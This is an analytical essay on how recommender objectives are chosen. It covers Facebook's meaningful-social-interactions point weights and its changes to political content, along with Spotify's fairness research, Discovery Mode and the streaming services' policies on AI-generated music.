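Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the change on 11 January 2018. In a post quoted by Fortune (2018), he wrote that he was changing his product teams' goal from "helping you find relevant content" to helping people have "more meaningful social interactions". Users would see more posts from friends, family and groups and fewer from businesses, brands and media, and Nieman Lab's *Facebook drastically changes News Feed to make it “good for people”* (2018) predicted that publishers who relied on Facebook for traffic would suffer. Users would also see fewer viral videos, according to The New York Times' *Facebook Overhauls News Feed to Focus on What Friends and Family Share* (2018).

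Facebook said the change was meant to improve well-being, citing research suggesting that passively consuming videos and articles is worse for people than interacting with others. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, described the aim as a feed "less about consuming media in isolation". Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice and said he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. Even if the research is right, it does not fully justify the new objective. Talking to friends may be good for people even if some comments under a post are not, and a ranking system can only count the comments.

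On 31 January, Facebook (2018) told investors that cutting back on viral video and other changes in the last quarter of 2017 had reduced time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. Zuckerberg put the fall at about 5% on the earnings call, according to a transcript on StatementDog. With 1.4 billion daily users, that is about two minutes each, out of roughly 43. Revenue in the same quarter was 47% higher than a year before. As the BBC's *Facebook users spending less time online* pointed out, the fall in time spent came before the January announcement. It is therefore evidence that Facebook would give up some viewing time, but it doesn't show the effect of the new ranking.

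Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second, less publicised reason in the internal documents, which was falling engagement. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Some staff feared that users might eventually leave. A team studied the decline and "never really figured out why", though it came to suspect that video and other professional content was part of the problem. In a training video, an employee gave both reasons: an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and the likelihood that people will leave an app that is bad for them.

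### What each interaction was worth

Facebook called its new metric meaningful social interactions, or MSI. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) describes an internal note from December 2017 that set out the points for each type of interaction in the first half of 2018. A like earned 1 point. An emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", earned 5, and so did a reshare without added text. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). Metz gives 15 points for replying to an event invitation, while Hagey and Horwitz list one kind of reply at 5 points and another at 30.

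Suppose a post receives 142 interactions:

| Interaction | Number | Points each | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Angry reaction | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Reshare without text | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Significant comment | 12 | 30 | 360 |
| Total | 142 | | 610 |

The twelve comments are 8% of the interactions but produce 59% of the points. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for the relationship between the people involved. The multiplier was 0.5 for people whose only connection was a shared group, which would give the post 305 points, and 0.3 for strangers, which would give it 183.

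The feed ranks posts by predicted interactions, so with the same weights, a 2% chance that someone will write a significant comment adds 0.6 to a post's score, twice as much as a 30% chance of a like.

Facebook had a little over a month to choose how many points each type of interaction would earn. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful, and found that respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about how. Staff also used experiments in which some posts had received a few extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. Comments therefore seem to have been given 30 points partly to address the company's own problem in 2017, which was getting people to post more. The surveys helped to "validate" and "fine tune" the points. Many respondents put a low value on having their posts reshared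 because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends, but a reshare with a few words added still earned the maximum.

A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had run three tests of the new scale before launch. She said the scale was no "sea change", since the ranking already used likes, comments and shares. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society thought the survey work looked quite limited, because the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

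### Early results

MSI at first met the company's needs by slowing the fall in comments and mostly improving the number of people using Facebook each day in August 2018 tests, according to Hagey and Horwitz. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by data scientists that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

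It is less clear whether Facebook gave up any user time. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as the company had predicted. According to a November 2019 research note cited by Metz, MSI increased both revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds in 2018. Both could be true if people spent longer in the feed and less time elsewhere on the site, but neither article gives figures.

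The gains also varied by country and didn't last. By April 2018 the new ranking was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook was mixing more video back into the feed in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased visits.

By then the metric was being used well beyond the ranking formula. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between ranking terms, launch metrics and team goals, and MSI seems to have served as all three. Frances Haugen, the product manager who disclosed the documents, said it also affected employees' bonuses (ABC News, 2021). This makes a bad proxy hard to fix, because a change that improves the feed but lowers the metric will look like a failure to almost everyone whose job is to evaluate it.

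### How comments and reshares came to favour anger

The launch formula scored a comment partly on its length and who wrote it, but not on its content. A five-word insult from a stranger in reply to a post would earn 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as many as nine likes from friends if friends' likes count in full. An angry reply from the original poster would also earn points.

Reshares added to the problem. One part of the ranking, "downstream MSI", ranked a post higher if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. Someone could see a post near the top of their feed because it was likely to start arguments among people they had never met. Company researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

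In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were the ones that spread. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

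The people who gave this testimony had reasons to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party could use the algorithm to excuse its own negative campaign. In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. That is only a correlation, since a provocative story could attract both clicks and angry comments. The best evidence comes from tests that changed the ranking. When Facebook reduced downstream MSI for posts on civic and health subjects, less false content spread, and the company adopted the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

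Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Whatever the metric was originally meant to represent, it now limited which safety measures Facebook would launch.

Demotion was a poor substitute for changing the weights. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems classified as bad, which was enough to push an average post, with a score of a few hundred, far down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Those posts would stay at the top of the feed even with their scores halved.

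### The angry reaction, from five points to none

The weight on the angry emoji is the best-known part of the story. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces it through the documents. The last column shows what the example post's 20 angry reactions would have contributed at each stage.

| Date | Points for an angry reaction | Other reactions | Points from 20 angry reactions |
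| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Autumn 2020 | 0 | 2 for "love" and "sad" | 0 |

Facebook originally gave emoji reactions more weight than likes because choosing an emoji takes an extra step and suggests a stronger response. It also wanted people to use the new buttons, and it often gave high weights to features it was promoting, such as live video, which could count up to 600 times as much as other posts. A staff member warned early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam and abuse. In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on toxic posts, poor-quality news and misinformation about politics and health. People also used the angry button to object to a post, as Zuckerberg had once publicly suggested, although this made Facebook show them similar content more often.

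Proposals to weight the emotional reactions differently circulated from July 2019, but the company rejected them at the last minute. A staff member later explained that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". Giving anger and love the same weight was also a judgement about their value, though probably an easier one to defend. Being able to defend the choice publicly also mattered in the final decision. Metz quotes a July 2020 document in which staff asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 points for anger would be "more externally defendable".

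After Facebook set the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence and were just as active as before, according to documents that Merrill and Oremus describe. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for these declines. Facebook also changed other weights around the same time and stopped counting single-character comments, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. Still, the fear that a safer ranking would reduce activity appears to have been mistaken in this case.

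The libertarian magazine Reason (2021) objected that coverage of the angry emoji ignored "love", which had the same weight and about 25 times as many clicks, 11 billion a week against 429 million. This is a good argument against the idea that Facebook mostly rewarded anger. Users also clicked "like" 63 billion times a week, so even at five points each, angry reactions would have produced under 2% of the points from likes, loves and angers together. But the researchers were concerned about which posts received the angry reactions. A signal that is tiny across the whole site can still make a large difference to posts about vaccines or elections. If the arithmetic of the example post is typical, the weight on comments mattered more than the weight on any emoji.

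### Facebook's reply

Facebook rejected the claim that it had knowingly promoted anger. Its policy communications director, Lena Pietsch, responded in a statement published in CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report, "The Facebook Whistleblower"*. She wrote that the change ranked conversations between family and friends above public content, and that research shows this is better for well-being. She added that polarisation in the United States had been growing since long before Facebook existed, and that polarisation was decreasing in some countries where Facebook use had increased.

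In *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to think that Facebook pushed angry content for profit, since advertisers don't want their ads next to it. He also asked whether a company that put profit first would have made a change that it knew would reduce time spent on Facebook. In *What the Wall Street Journal got wrong*, Nick Clegg (2021), the company's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of "cherry-picking" quotes and argued that some fixes researchers suggested have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits.

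The point about polarisation addresses a broader accusation than the one the researchers made. They thought the ranking gave angry posts an advantage on Facebook, which could be true even if it had no measurable effect on how divided a country is. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election tested for effects on that kind of division. Zuckerberg's point about time has some merit, but the company cared about more than time. The documents describe an effort to increase comments and daily users, and he was unwilling to accept a large drop in the metric that tracked such interactions. Advertisers give Facebook a reason to avoid angry content, but that doesn't guarantee that a formula designed for another purpose will avoid it.

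A former member of Facebook's integrity staff, who worked on harmful content, gave a better reason for caution in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*. Many of the documents are posts and comments on an internal network where anyone could write about anything. With names and job titles redacted, a reader often can't tell a decision-maker from someone procrastinating. This casts more doubt on the quotations about internal debates than on the point values or test results. A spokesperson also confirmed to Merrill and Oremus that the angry reaction was still worth zero points.

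### Political content, reduced and then restored

In February 2021 Facebook started to reduce political content in the feed. Stepanov and Gupta (2021) wrote in *Political Content in Feeds* that the company was doing this because people "don't want political content to take over their News Feed". Anna Stepanov had presented the fixes to Zuckerberg a year earlier. The company began with a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, then the United States, and promised to survey people about the results.

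By August, Facebook had decided to rank political posts with less weight on how likely someone was to comment or share, and more on how likely they were to give negative feedback. This resembled what its researchers had been recommending for MSI. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. They also noted that Facebook was under criticism for how protesters had used it before the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook applied the change worldwide in July 2022.

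The evidence Facebook published was thin. In May 2022 it reported that people in the tests said they saw less content they did not find valuable. This is relevant, but the company gave no numbers and did not say whether people also lost political posts they valued. In July it concluded that the lower weights were an effective way to reduce political content. This confirms only that the method works, not that political content should be reduced. It is also unclear how much political content people saw. The company had put it at 6% of what Americans saw in their feeds in November 2020, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, but Stepanov and Gupta's post now gives about 3%, with a note that the number changed in November 2022.

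On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook, Instagram and Threads, all owned by Meta, would gradually bring political content back. According to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press, he recalled that people had asked for less politics because it was making them stressed. "It feels like we're in a new era now," he said, and the company was starting to get feedback that people wanted this content again. He gave no figures to support this.

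Both explanations could be true. Many people may have been tired of politics after the 2020 election and more interested in it four years later. Meta could have shown this by asking comparable groups of users the same question in both periods and publishing the answers, ideally with a rule for how large a change in opinion would justify a change in ranking. Stepanov and Gupta's post, which Meta kept updating until 2025, contains no such comparison. Its January 2025 entry mentions only continual testing and "refining our approach based on feedback". If a company can justify both a decision and its opposite by saying users want it, without publishing the evidence, outsiders cannot tell when the claim is false.

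The timing suggests another, political motive. Oreskovic (2025) described the technology industry's rapid changes in the two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, and quoted Zuckerberg, who accused foreign governments of censorship and was enthusiastic about working with Trump against them. The 2021 reduction also came at a politically convenient time, just after the Capitol riot. The timing can't establish what Meta's managers were thinking, but in both cases a political motive explains it at least as well as a change in users' preferences does.

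Most attention in January 2025 went to Meta's decision to end its American fact-checking programme. *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* argues that Meta's ranking changes were less clear but probably more important. It cites an estimate that fact-checkers completed 302 checks in the United States in January 2020, far too few to affect a site of that size.

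Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated in September 2025, says the company doesn't want to "get between people and the posts they may find valuable" and will treat political content more like other content. Taken literally, this would also restore the weight of comments and shares, which Facebook had lowered for political posts because they were poor guides to what people valued.

Facebook also reversed its default for political content. When it introduced a control for this content in September 2024, switching away from the default could increase the amount a person saw. By May 2025, switching away reduced it. The control was still available, but Facebook had changed the default for everyone who left it alone. That change matters more than the control itself because only a few per cent of users adjust most ranking controls.

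### How the details became public

Facebook had never published the weights. In 2017 it told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes", when they counted five times as much. It has often justified this secrecy by saying that people with bad intentions could exploit the details.

Haugen left the company in May 2021 with copies of internal documents. In September, The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on them, including the one by Hagey and Horwitz. Her lawyers gave the documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, and redacted versions to Congress. Seventeen news organisations, including Metz's employer, CNN, then obtained the redacted versions. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin made 37 of the original files on ranking public in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, with outside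 experts helping to decide what to redact. They left out two notes from a series on the MSI metric because the notes contained sensitive information.

The direct consequences were mostly hearings. Haugen testified before a Senate subcommittee on 5 October 2021 and before the British Parliament later that month. Blumenthal (2021), who chaired the subcommittee, wrote to Zuckerberg on 20 October asking him to testify as well, but about Instagram and children rather than the weights in the News Feed. Zuckerberg told investors that the coverage was a coordinated effort to use leaked documents selectively, according to *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg strikes back at media coverage and Apple* (Vanian, 2021).

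Facebook had changed the angry reaction and made its first cuts to political content before the leak, so none of this caused them. The disclosure let outsiders compare the company's public explanations with its internal ones, but a Senate subcommittee has no power to set ranking weights. The later US trials and the European Commission's July 2026 findings on Meta belong to separate proceedings.

Zuckerberg warned staff that attacking companies for studying their own effects would teach those companies that it is "safer not to look at all". He had an interest in making this argument, but the problem he described does limit what can be learned from leaks. Leaks reveal only what a company chose to investigate and write down, and other companies may write down less to avoid the same criticism.

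### The "Your Algorithm" controls

Meta has since given users a way to tell the recommender what they want. It began testing a control called Your Algorithm on Reels, Instagram's short videos, in October 2025. It extended the control to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Instagram lists topics likely to interest the user, based on their activity, and the user can add or remove topics. On Reels, users can also view sample videos for each topic (RTTNews, *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*).

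Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, gave his reasons in a post reproduced in Civic Tech Guide's *Your Algorithm*. He wrote that "our sense of agency gets smaller" as software gets better at predicting what people want, and that most of what appears in the main feed of every major app now comes from accounts users never chose to follow. He also credited this model with much of the apps' importance, and the control keeps it while letting people correct it.

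In October 2026, Meta added a chatbot prompt to the topic list for Facebook's main feed and Reels, which lets users type requests in ordinary language (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). If someone marks a post as interesting or not interesting, Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it. Meta says recommendations respond immediately.

A ranking formula can't use a sentence directly, so a language model presumably has to turn each request into topics or other features that the recommender can match with posts. "Less politics" is harder to translate than "less football" because it depends on what counts as political. Meta's definition covers posts potentially related to laws, elections or social topics, so a user who is tired of campaign slogans could also lose posts about a local school closure. Follow-up questions may help because they let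 the user point to a particular post and explain what was wrong with it.

Meta uses thousands of signals to predict what each person will find most interesting, and a user's request for more gardening posts only adds to those signals. The user still can't choose how much a comment counts relative to a like, which posts Meta demotes, or which metric Meta uses to decide whether to launch a new version of the ranking.

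As with YouTube's "not interested" button, the company also decides how much weight a request gets relative to behaviour. Suppose someone asks for less celebrity gossip but watches it whenever it appears. If the gossip comes back a week later, they can't tell whether the language model misinterpreted the request or the ranking gave more weight to what they watched.

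## How Spotify and Deezer steer what people listen to

A music recommender affects both listeners, who want songs they like, and artists, who earn nothing from songs that nobody hears. *Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* (2020) uses Spotify as an example of such a two-sided market. It defines recommendations as fair to providers, here the artists, if they all have an equal chance of exposure. No service could fully achieve that and still play people what they like, so it has to decide how much listener satisfaction to give up for more equal exposure.

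The service also has a financial interest in what it recommends, because some tracks cost it more than others. Spotify publicly acknowledges that commercial considerations, such as the cost of content, may influence its recommendations. It doesn't publish how it weights its objectives, but its researchers have published detailed studies of how different objectives would affect listeners and artists.

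### What exposure for less popular artists costs listeners

Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Fair Marketplace*, studied what happens when Spotify picks playlists partly for their fairness to artists. They sorted artists into groups by popularity and scored each playlist by how well it mixed the groups:

fairness = √(artists from group 1) + √(artists from group 2) + …

Because of the square roots, each further artist from the same group adds less. Ten artists from one group score √10, or about 3.2, while two artists from each of five groups score 5 × √2, or about 7.1. This definition of fairness rewards a mixture of groups, so a playlist of ten unknown artists scores no better than one of ten stars, which unknown artists might well consider unfair.

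The simplest of their rules combined this score with the playlist's predicted relevance to the listener:

score = (1 − w) × relevance + w × fairness

Testing many values of w on live users would have been expensive, so the researchers estimated the results from past data. They looked for cases in which the new rule would have chosen the playlist the listener actually got, and checked how satisfied that listener was. They gave more weight to playlists the old system seldom showed, much as YouTube's researchers gave more weight to survey answers from people who seldom respond.

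*Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, describes a study of 400,000 users, 49,000 artists and 5,000 playlists. Choosing playlists for fairness alone reduced satisfaction by 35% compared with choosing for relevance alone, but giving fairness a weight of up to 20% did not reduce satisfaction significantly. Satisfaction was highest under a rule that guaranteed a minimum of relevance. Adjusting the balance to each listener's taste for varied playlists also worked better than using one balance for everyone, though it presumably means that less popular artists mostly reach people who were already open to them.

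The study suggests that making playlists fairer reduces relevance only slightly at first, then much more. *Fairness in Ranking* goes too far in citing it as evidence that fairness and relevance need not conflict, since very few of the highly relevant playlists were also very fair, and the 35% loss is large. Even the small initial loss is an estimate from old data. Mehrotra and colleagues presented their findings as a guide for future designs and did not report that Spotify had started using a fairness weight.

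### Artist gender and a simulated re-ranking

Popularity is only one way to group artists. For *What is fair?*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) interviewed artists about what would make a streaming platform fair. Earlier research had mostly left out artists' views. The artists raised popularity bias, transparency, gender balance and quotas for local music, which some governments have since addressed by law.

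The same three researchers followed up on the point about gender in *Break the Loop* (2021). They trained a standard recommender on the public listening records of about 330,000 people. About a quarter of the artists these people listened to were women. The recommender ranked women lower than men, and on average the first woman appeared at the seventh or eighth recommendation.

The researchers then moved every male artist down a fixed number of places and simulated repeated rounds of listening. In each round, simulated listeners played what the recommender suggested, and the recommender learned from what they played. Women's exposure grew over successive rounds because the listening data included more of their music. In an ordinary recommender, the same feedback loop can reduce women's exposure.

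The simulation's main weakness is that its listeners accept whatever is recommended. Real listeners might skip unfamiliar artists, which would weaken the loop. It is also unclear how far the result applies to Spotify. Epps-Darling and colleagues (2020) found that the music people chose for themselves there leaned slightly more towards men than their recommended listening did. Spotify's recommender may therefore have reflected an imbalance more than it added to one, though a service aiming for balance would have to correct for it either way.

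### Recommended and self-chosen listening

A playlist can include many kinds of artist and still sound much the same from song to song. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the songs each person played varied in sound, using records of over 100 million subscribers who streamed about 70 billion songs in 28 days of July 2019.

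They first needed a measure of how similar two songs are. Spotify trains a model on more than 850 million playlists, mostly made by users, which gives each song a position in a 40-dimensional space. Songs that often appear together in playlists end up close together. The researchers then calculated each listener's average position, and measured how closely that listener's songs point in the same direction as the average:

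score = average of cos(angle between a song and the listener's average)

Someone who plays only one song scores 1. Someone who divides their time equally between two songs at right angles to each other scores about 0.71, because their average is 45 degrees from each song. A lower score means broader listening. Unlike a count of songs, the measure treats a funk song and a Gregorian chant as more varied than two songs by the Beatles.

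The vast majority of users listened to more varied music when they chose it themselves than when Spotify chose it for them. Users whose listening became more varied over a year also shifted away from Spotify's selections and towards their own collections.

Spotify's "algorithmic" selections here include playlists curated by editors as well as personalised playlists and radio, so the label is loose. *Follow the guides*, a study of a music platform's users, separated algorithmic from editorial recommendations and found that one can increase the diversity of what a person listens to while the other reduces it, depending on the listener.

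Broad listeners were also more likely to stay on Spotify. Among the least active subscribers, those with narrow tastes were 30 percentage points more likely than the average subscriber to have left a year later, while those with broad tastes were only 5 points more likely. Among the most active free users, the broadest listeners were 35 points more likely than the narrowest to become paying subscribers. These are large differences for a company that depends on subscriptions, but Anderson and colleagues say they don't know the cause. Keen music fans may both explore more and stay longer, in which case recommending more variety to everyone else would not improve retention.

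The paper's one live experiment instead tested whether broad and narrow listeners respond differently to the same ranking. For a week, 540,000 free users who opened playlists of hits from a particular decade got songs ranked in one of three ways: by general popularity, by similarity to what the user usually plays, or by a trained model that predicted whether the user would finish the song.

| Change in ranking | Listeners | Songs streamed | Songs skipped |
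| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From popularity to similarity | Broad | +10.03% | +4.71% |
| From popularity to similarity | Narrow | +25.66% | +2.89% |
| From similarity to trained model | Broad | +1.82% | +0.90% |
| From similarity to trained model | Narrow | +1.30% | −9.76% |

Ranking by similarity increased streaming for everyone, but far more for people with narrow tastes. A one-week test is too short to show whether this ranking also narrows what people listen to over time.

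In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) report a randomised experiment on how personalised podcast recommendations affected listening on Spotify. Some users got recommendations based on their music listening, and others got shows popular with people of similar age and background. Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.90% and reduced the average variety of each person's podcast listening by 11.51%. Variety across all users rose by 5.96%, because different people heard different shows and more kinds of show found an audience. Whether diversity rose or fell therefore depends on whether one considers the listener or the podcaster.

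### Optimising for months of listening

In later research, Spotify tried to judge a recommendation by what happens over the following months. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a podcast recommender that does this. Suppose a listener has a 10% chance of trying one show and would return to it on two days, and a 5% chance of trying another and would return to it on ten. The first show ranks higher by the chance of a play, but the second ranks higher by expected days of listening, with 0.5 days against 0.2.

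A company has to wait months to find out whether a recommendation succeeded. In *Impatient Bandits* (2023), McDonald and colleagues reduced the wait for new shows by combining early signs, such as whether people came back within days, with complete two-month records of older shows. The system updates its estimate as more days of data arrive. On podcast data, this did better than relying on short-term signals or waiting for the full result.

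Of these studies, the one by Maystre and colleagues seems most clearly to have changed the service. They report that Spotify deployed their system for hundreds of millions of listeners and that the system substantially improved long-term results in A/B tests. They still measure success by listening, though over a longer period, so their measure, like retention, counts habit as well as enjoyment.

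### Discovery Mode

Rights holders can pay Spotify to give chosen songs extra exposure through Discovery Mode, which the company began testing in 2020. A label or artist marks songs as priorities, and Spotify makes them more likely to appear in radio, autoplay (the music that continues when someone's own selection ends) and some personalised mixes. Spotify charges no fee in advance but keeps 30% of the recording royalties that the songs earn in those places.

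A song in the programme needs about 43% more streams there to earn what it did before, since 1 ÷ 0.7 is about 1.43. Joining may still benefit a single artist. But radio and autoplay have room for a limited number of songs, so if every rights holder joined, their extra exposure would largely cancel out and they would all earn less. Artists who stay out may lose places to those who join.

Discovery Mode changes the objective so that two songs with the same predicted appeal no longer have the same score. Spotify doesn't publish the size of the boost, so neither listeners nor artists can measure the change. Discovery Mode also gives Spotify a reason to prefer the song on which it pays less.

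Critics call Spotify's Discovery Mode payola, the practice of secretly paying radio stations to play a record. *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* (2025), a New York subscriber's legal complaint, describes it as a modern, algorithmic form of pay-for-play. Capolongo said she had long preferred music outside the mainstream, but that Spotify kept recommending Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber. She argued that Spotify deceives people when it markets such recommendations as personal.

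Spotify responded that the suit misrepresents the feature. It said that Discovery Mode doesn't buy plays or affect editorial playlists, that it works only in limited parts of the app, and that the company discloses it in the app and on its website. The comparison with radio is also imperfect, because a personalised system still predicts whether each listener will like the song, and Spotify collects its share only if people play it.

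The dispute therefore depends mostly on what counts as disclosure. A general notice lets listeners know that money can affect recommendations, but not which songs it affected. Capolongo's list of stars is weaker evidence, since a recommender that favours popular songs could produce the same feed without payment.

### Deezer's exclusion of AI-generated music

In 2025 Deezer, a French streaming service, began to detect tracks made entirely by AI, label them, and keep them out of algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. People can still search for them. By August 2026 Deezer had excluded more than 42 million tracks, according to the company's announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

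The detector looks for traces that music generators leave in the sound. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by Afchar and colleagues at Deezer, explains one of these. Many generators build up a waveform in steps that each increase its resolution, and these steps leave small, regularly spaced peaks in the frequency spectrum. The peaks come from the generator's design, not the music it was trained on, so they can identify its output in any style. According to Wendel, the deployed tool recognises music from the most widely used generators, such as Suno and Udio. Deezer can extend it to other generators if it has examples of their output, and says it has made progress on detecting music without such examples.

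Detection errors matter because Deezer receives so many tracks. Nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks arrive each day, which is more than half of the total on peak days. The Next Web's *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles* reports that the share was 44% as recently as April 2026. If Deezer also receives about 90,000 human-made tracks a day, a detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them would hide about 90 a day.

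Hardly anyone listens to most of this AI-generated music. It accounts for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If 85% are fraudulent, genuine streams of AI music make up only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Fraudsters upload tracks and have bots play them to collect royalties. Streaming services generally divide a pool of money according to each track's share of streams, so every fake stream takes money from other artists.

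Deezer gave fraud, transparency and protection of the royalty pool as its reasons for excluding AI music from recommendations. The fraud argument is weaker than it first seems, because Deezer already withholds royalties from any streams it identifies as manipulated, whoever made the track, and a bot doesn't need a recommendation to find a song. The exclusion mainly stops real listeners from coming across AI music by chance, which keeps more of their listening, and the royalties, for human artists. This aim is defensible, but it is a choice to favour human artists, and it also affects people who upload AI music honestly.

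Deezer's surveys show clearer support for labelling AI music than for excluding it from recommendations. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports on 9,000 people in eight countries. Eighty per cent wanted labels on AI music, and 72% of streaming users wanted to know when a service recommends it. Only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter it out, and 61% would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. Excluding AI music from everyone's recommendations goes further than most of these users asked for.

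Some of Deezer's most striking figures need careful reading. In its 2025 survey, 97% of people failed to tell AI songs from human ones in a test with two AI songs and one real one. If passing meant getting all three right, random guessers would fail about 88% of the time, so the choice of songs must have misled people. In 2026, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, while 57% of the people who moved to Deezer from other services that October had at least one such track. These are different groups, and a single track in a large library is enough to count. Deezer also sells its detection technology to other companies, so it benefits when the problem looks large.

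Deezer has since gone further, announcing in July 2026 that it would delete tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for several months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). In October it promised a switch, due by the end of the year, that would also remove AI tracks and artists from a user's search results. Users who want a complete filter could then have one without imposing it on others, although the exclusion from recommendations still applies to everyone.

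### What Spotify and Tidal have done

Spotify first treated AI music as part of a wider spam problem. In its September 2025 policy, reprinted by MyJoyOnline, it said that its annual payouts had grown from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024, which attracts people who upload duplicates, very short tracks and other junk. It announced a filter that would tag such tracks and stop recommending them, and planned to introduce it slowly to avoid penalising the wrong uploaders. In October 2026 Spotify said it had taken 50 million "slop and spam" tracks out of recommendations, but *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* (Holt, 2026) points out that it has not necessarily deleted them.

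In August 2026 Spotify announced a badge for "AI Personas", artist profiles that appear to show a human but don't represent a real person. Spotify keeps music from these profiles out of recommendations unless a listener follows the artist or searches for it. It said listeners dislike discovering that an artist who seemed human isn't, according to TechRepublic's *Spotify to Flag AI ‘Personas’ and Keep Them Out of Recommendations* (2026). The Velvet Sundown had made the issue well known by gaining a large audience in 2025 before anyone could establish whether the band's members existed.

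Deezer and Spotify thus exclude different things. Deezer judges how the music was made, while Spotify's badge depends on who the artist claims to be. A real person who releases fully generated songs under their own name would lose recommendations on Deezer but wouldn't get Spotify's badge. An invented singer with an AI-generated face and songs played by human musicians would get the badge but pass Deezer's test. Deezer's rule protects human music-making and Spotify's protects listeners from being misled about an artist, so a service that wanted to do both would need both rules.

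Tidal, a smaller service, labels wholly AI-generated music and pays no royalties for it, but doesn't remove it, according to 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won't Pay Royalties for AI Generated Music*. Withholding royalties removes the motive for fraud more directly than a change in ranking does. It also makes these tracks free for Tidal to play, which could tempt a service to recommend them more.

### Who can check

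Artists see how many streams they get, but they can't tell from a drop whether listeners lost interest, a competitor joined Discovery Mode or a filter misfired. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) explains that Spotify notifies profiles it intends to badge and lets them appeal, and that listeners can see whether the artist or Spotify applied the badge. Spotify decides the appeals itself. Law360's *Spotify Beats Rapper's Bot-Streaming Royalty Suit For Good* reports that a federal judge in California permanently dismissed a proposed class action by the rapper RBX over fake streams, finding that Spotify had no duty to protect artists from misconduct by others.

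Large rights holders are in a stronger position because they can compare results across a whole catalogue and negotiate over royalties. But they also take part in Discovery Mode, so they have less reason than listeners to want every paid boost disclosed.

Capolongo sued Spotify, seeking damages for subscribers across the United States and an order making the company disclose when payment influences a recommendation. On 30 April 2026 the judge, Koeltl, sent her claims to private arbitration because she had accepted Spotify's terms of use. He did not decide whether Discovery Mode is deceptive. He also held her to the terms' ban on class actions (Koeltl, 2026, *Capolongo v Spotify Memorandum Opinion and Order*), and Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in 'payola' lawsuit* reports that he dismissed the class claims permanently.

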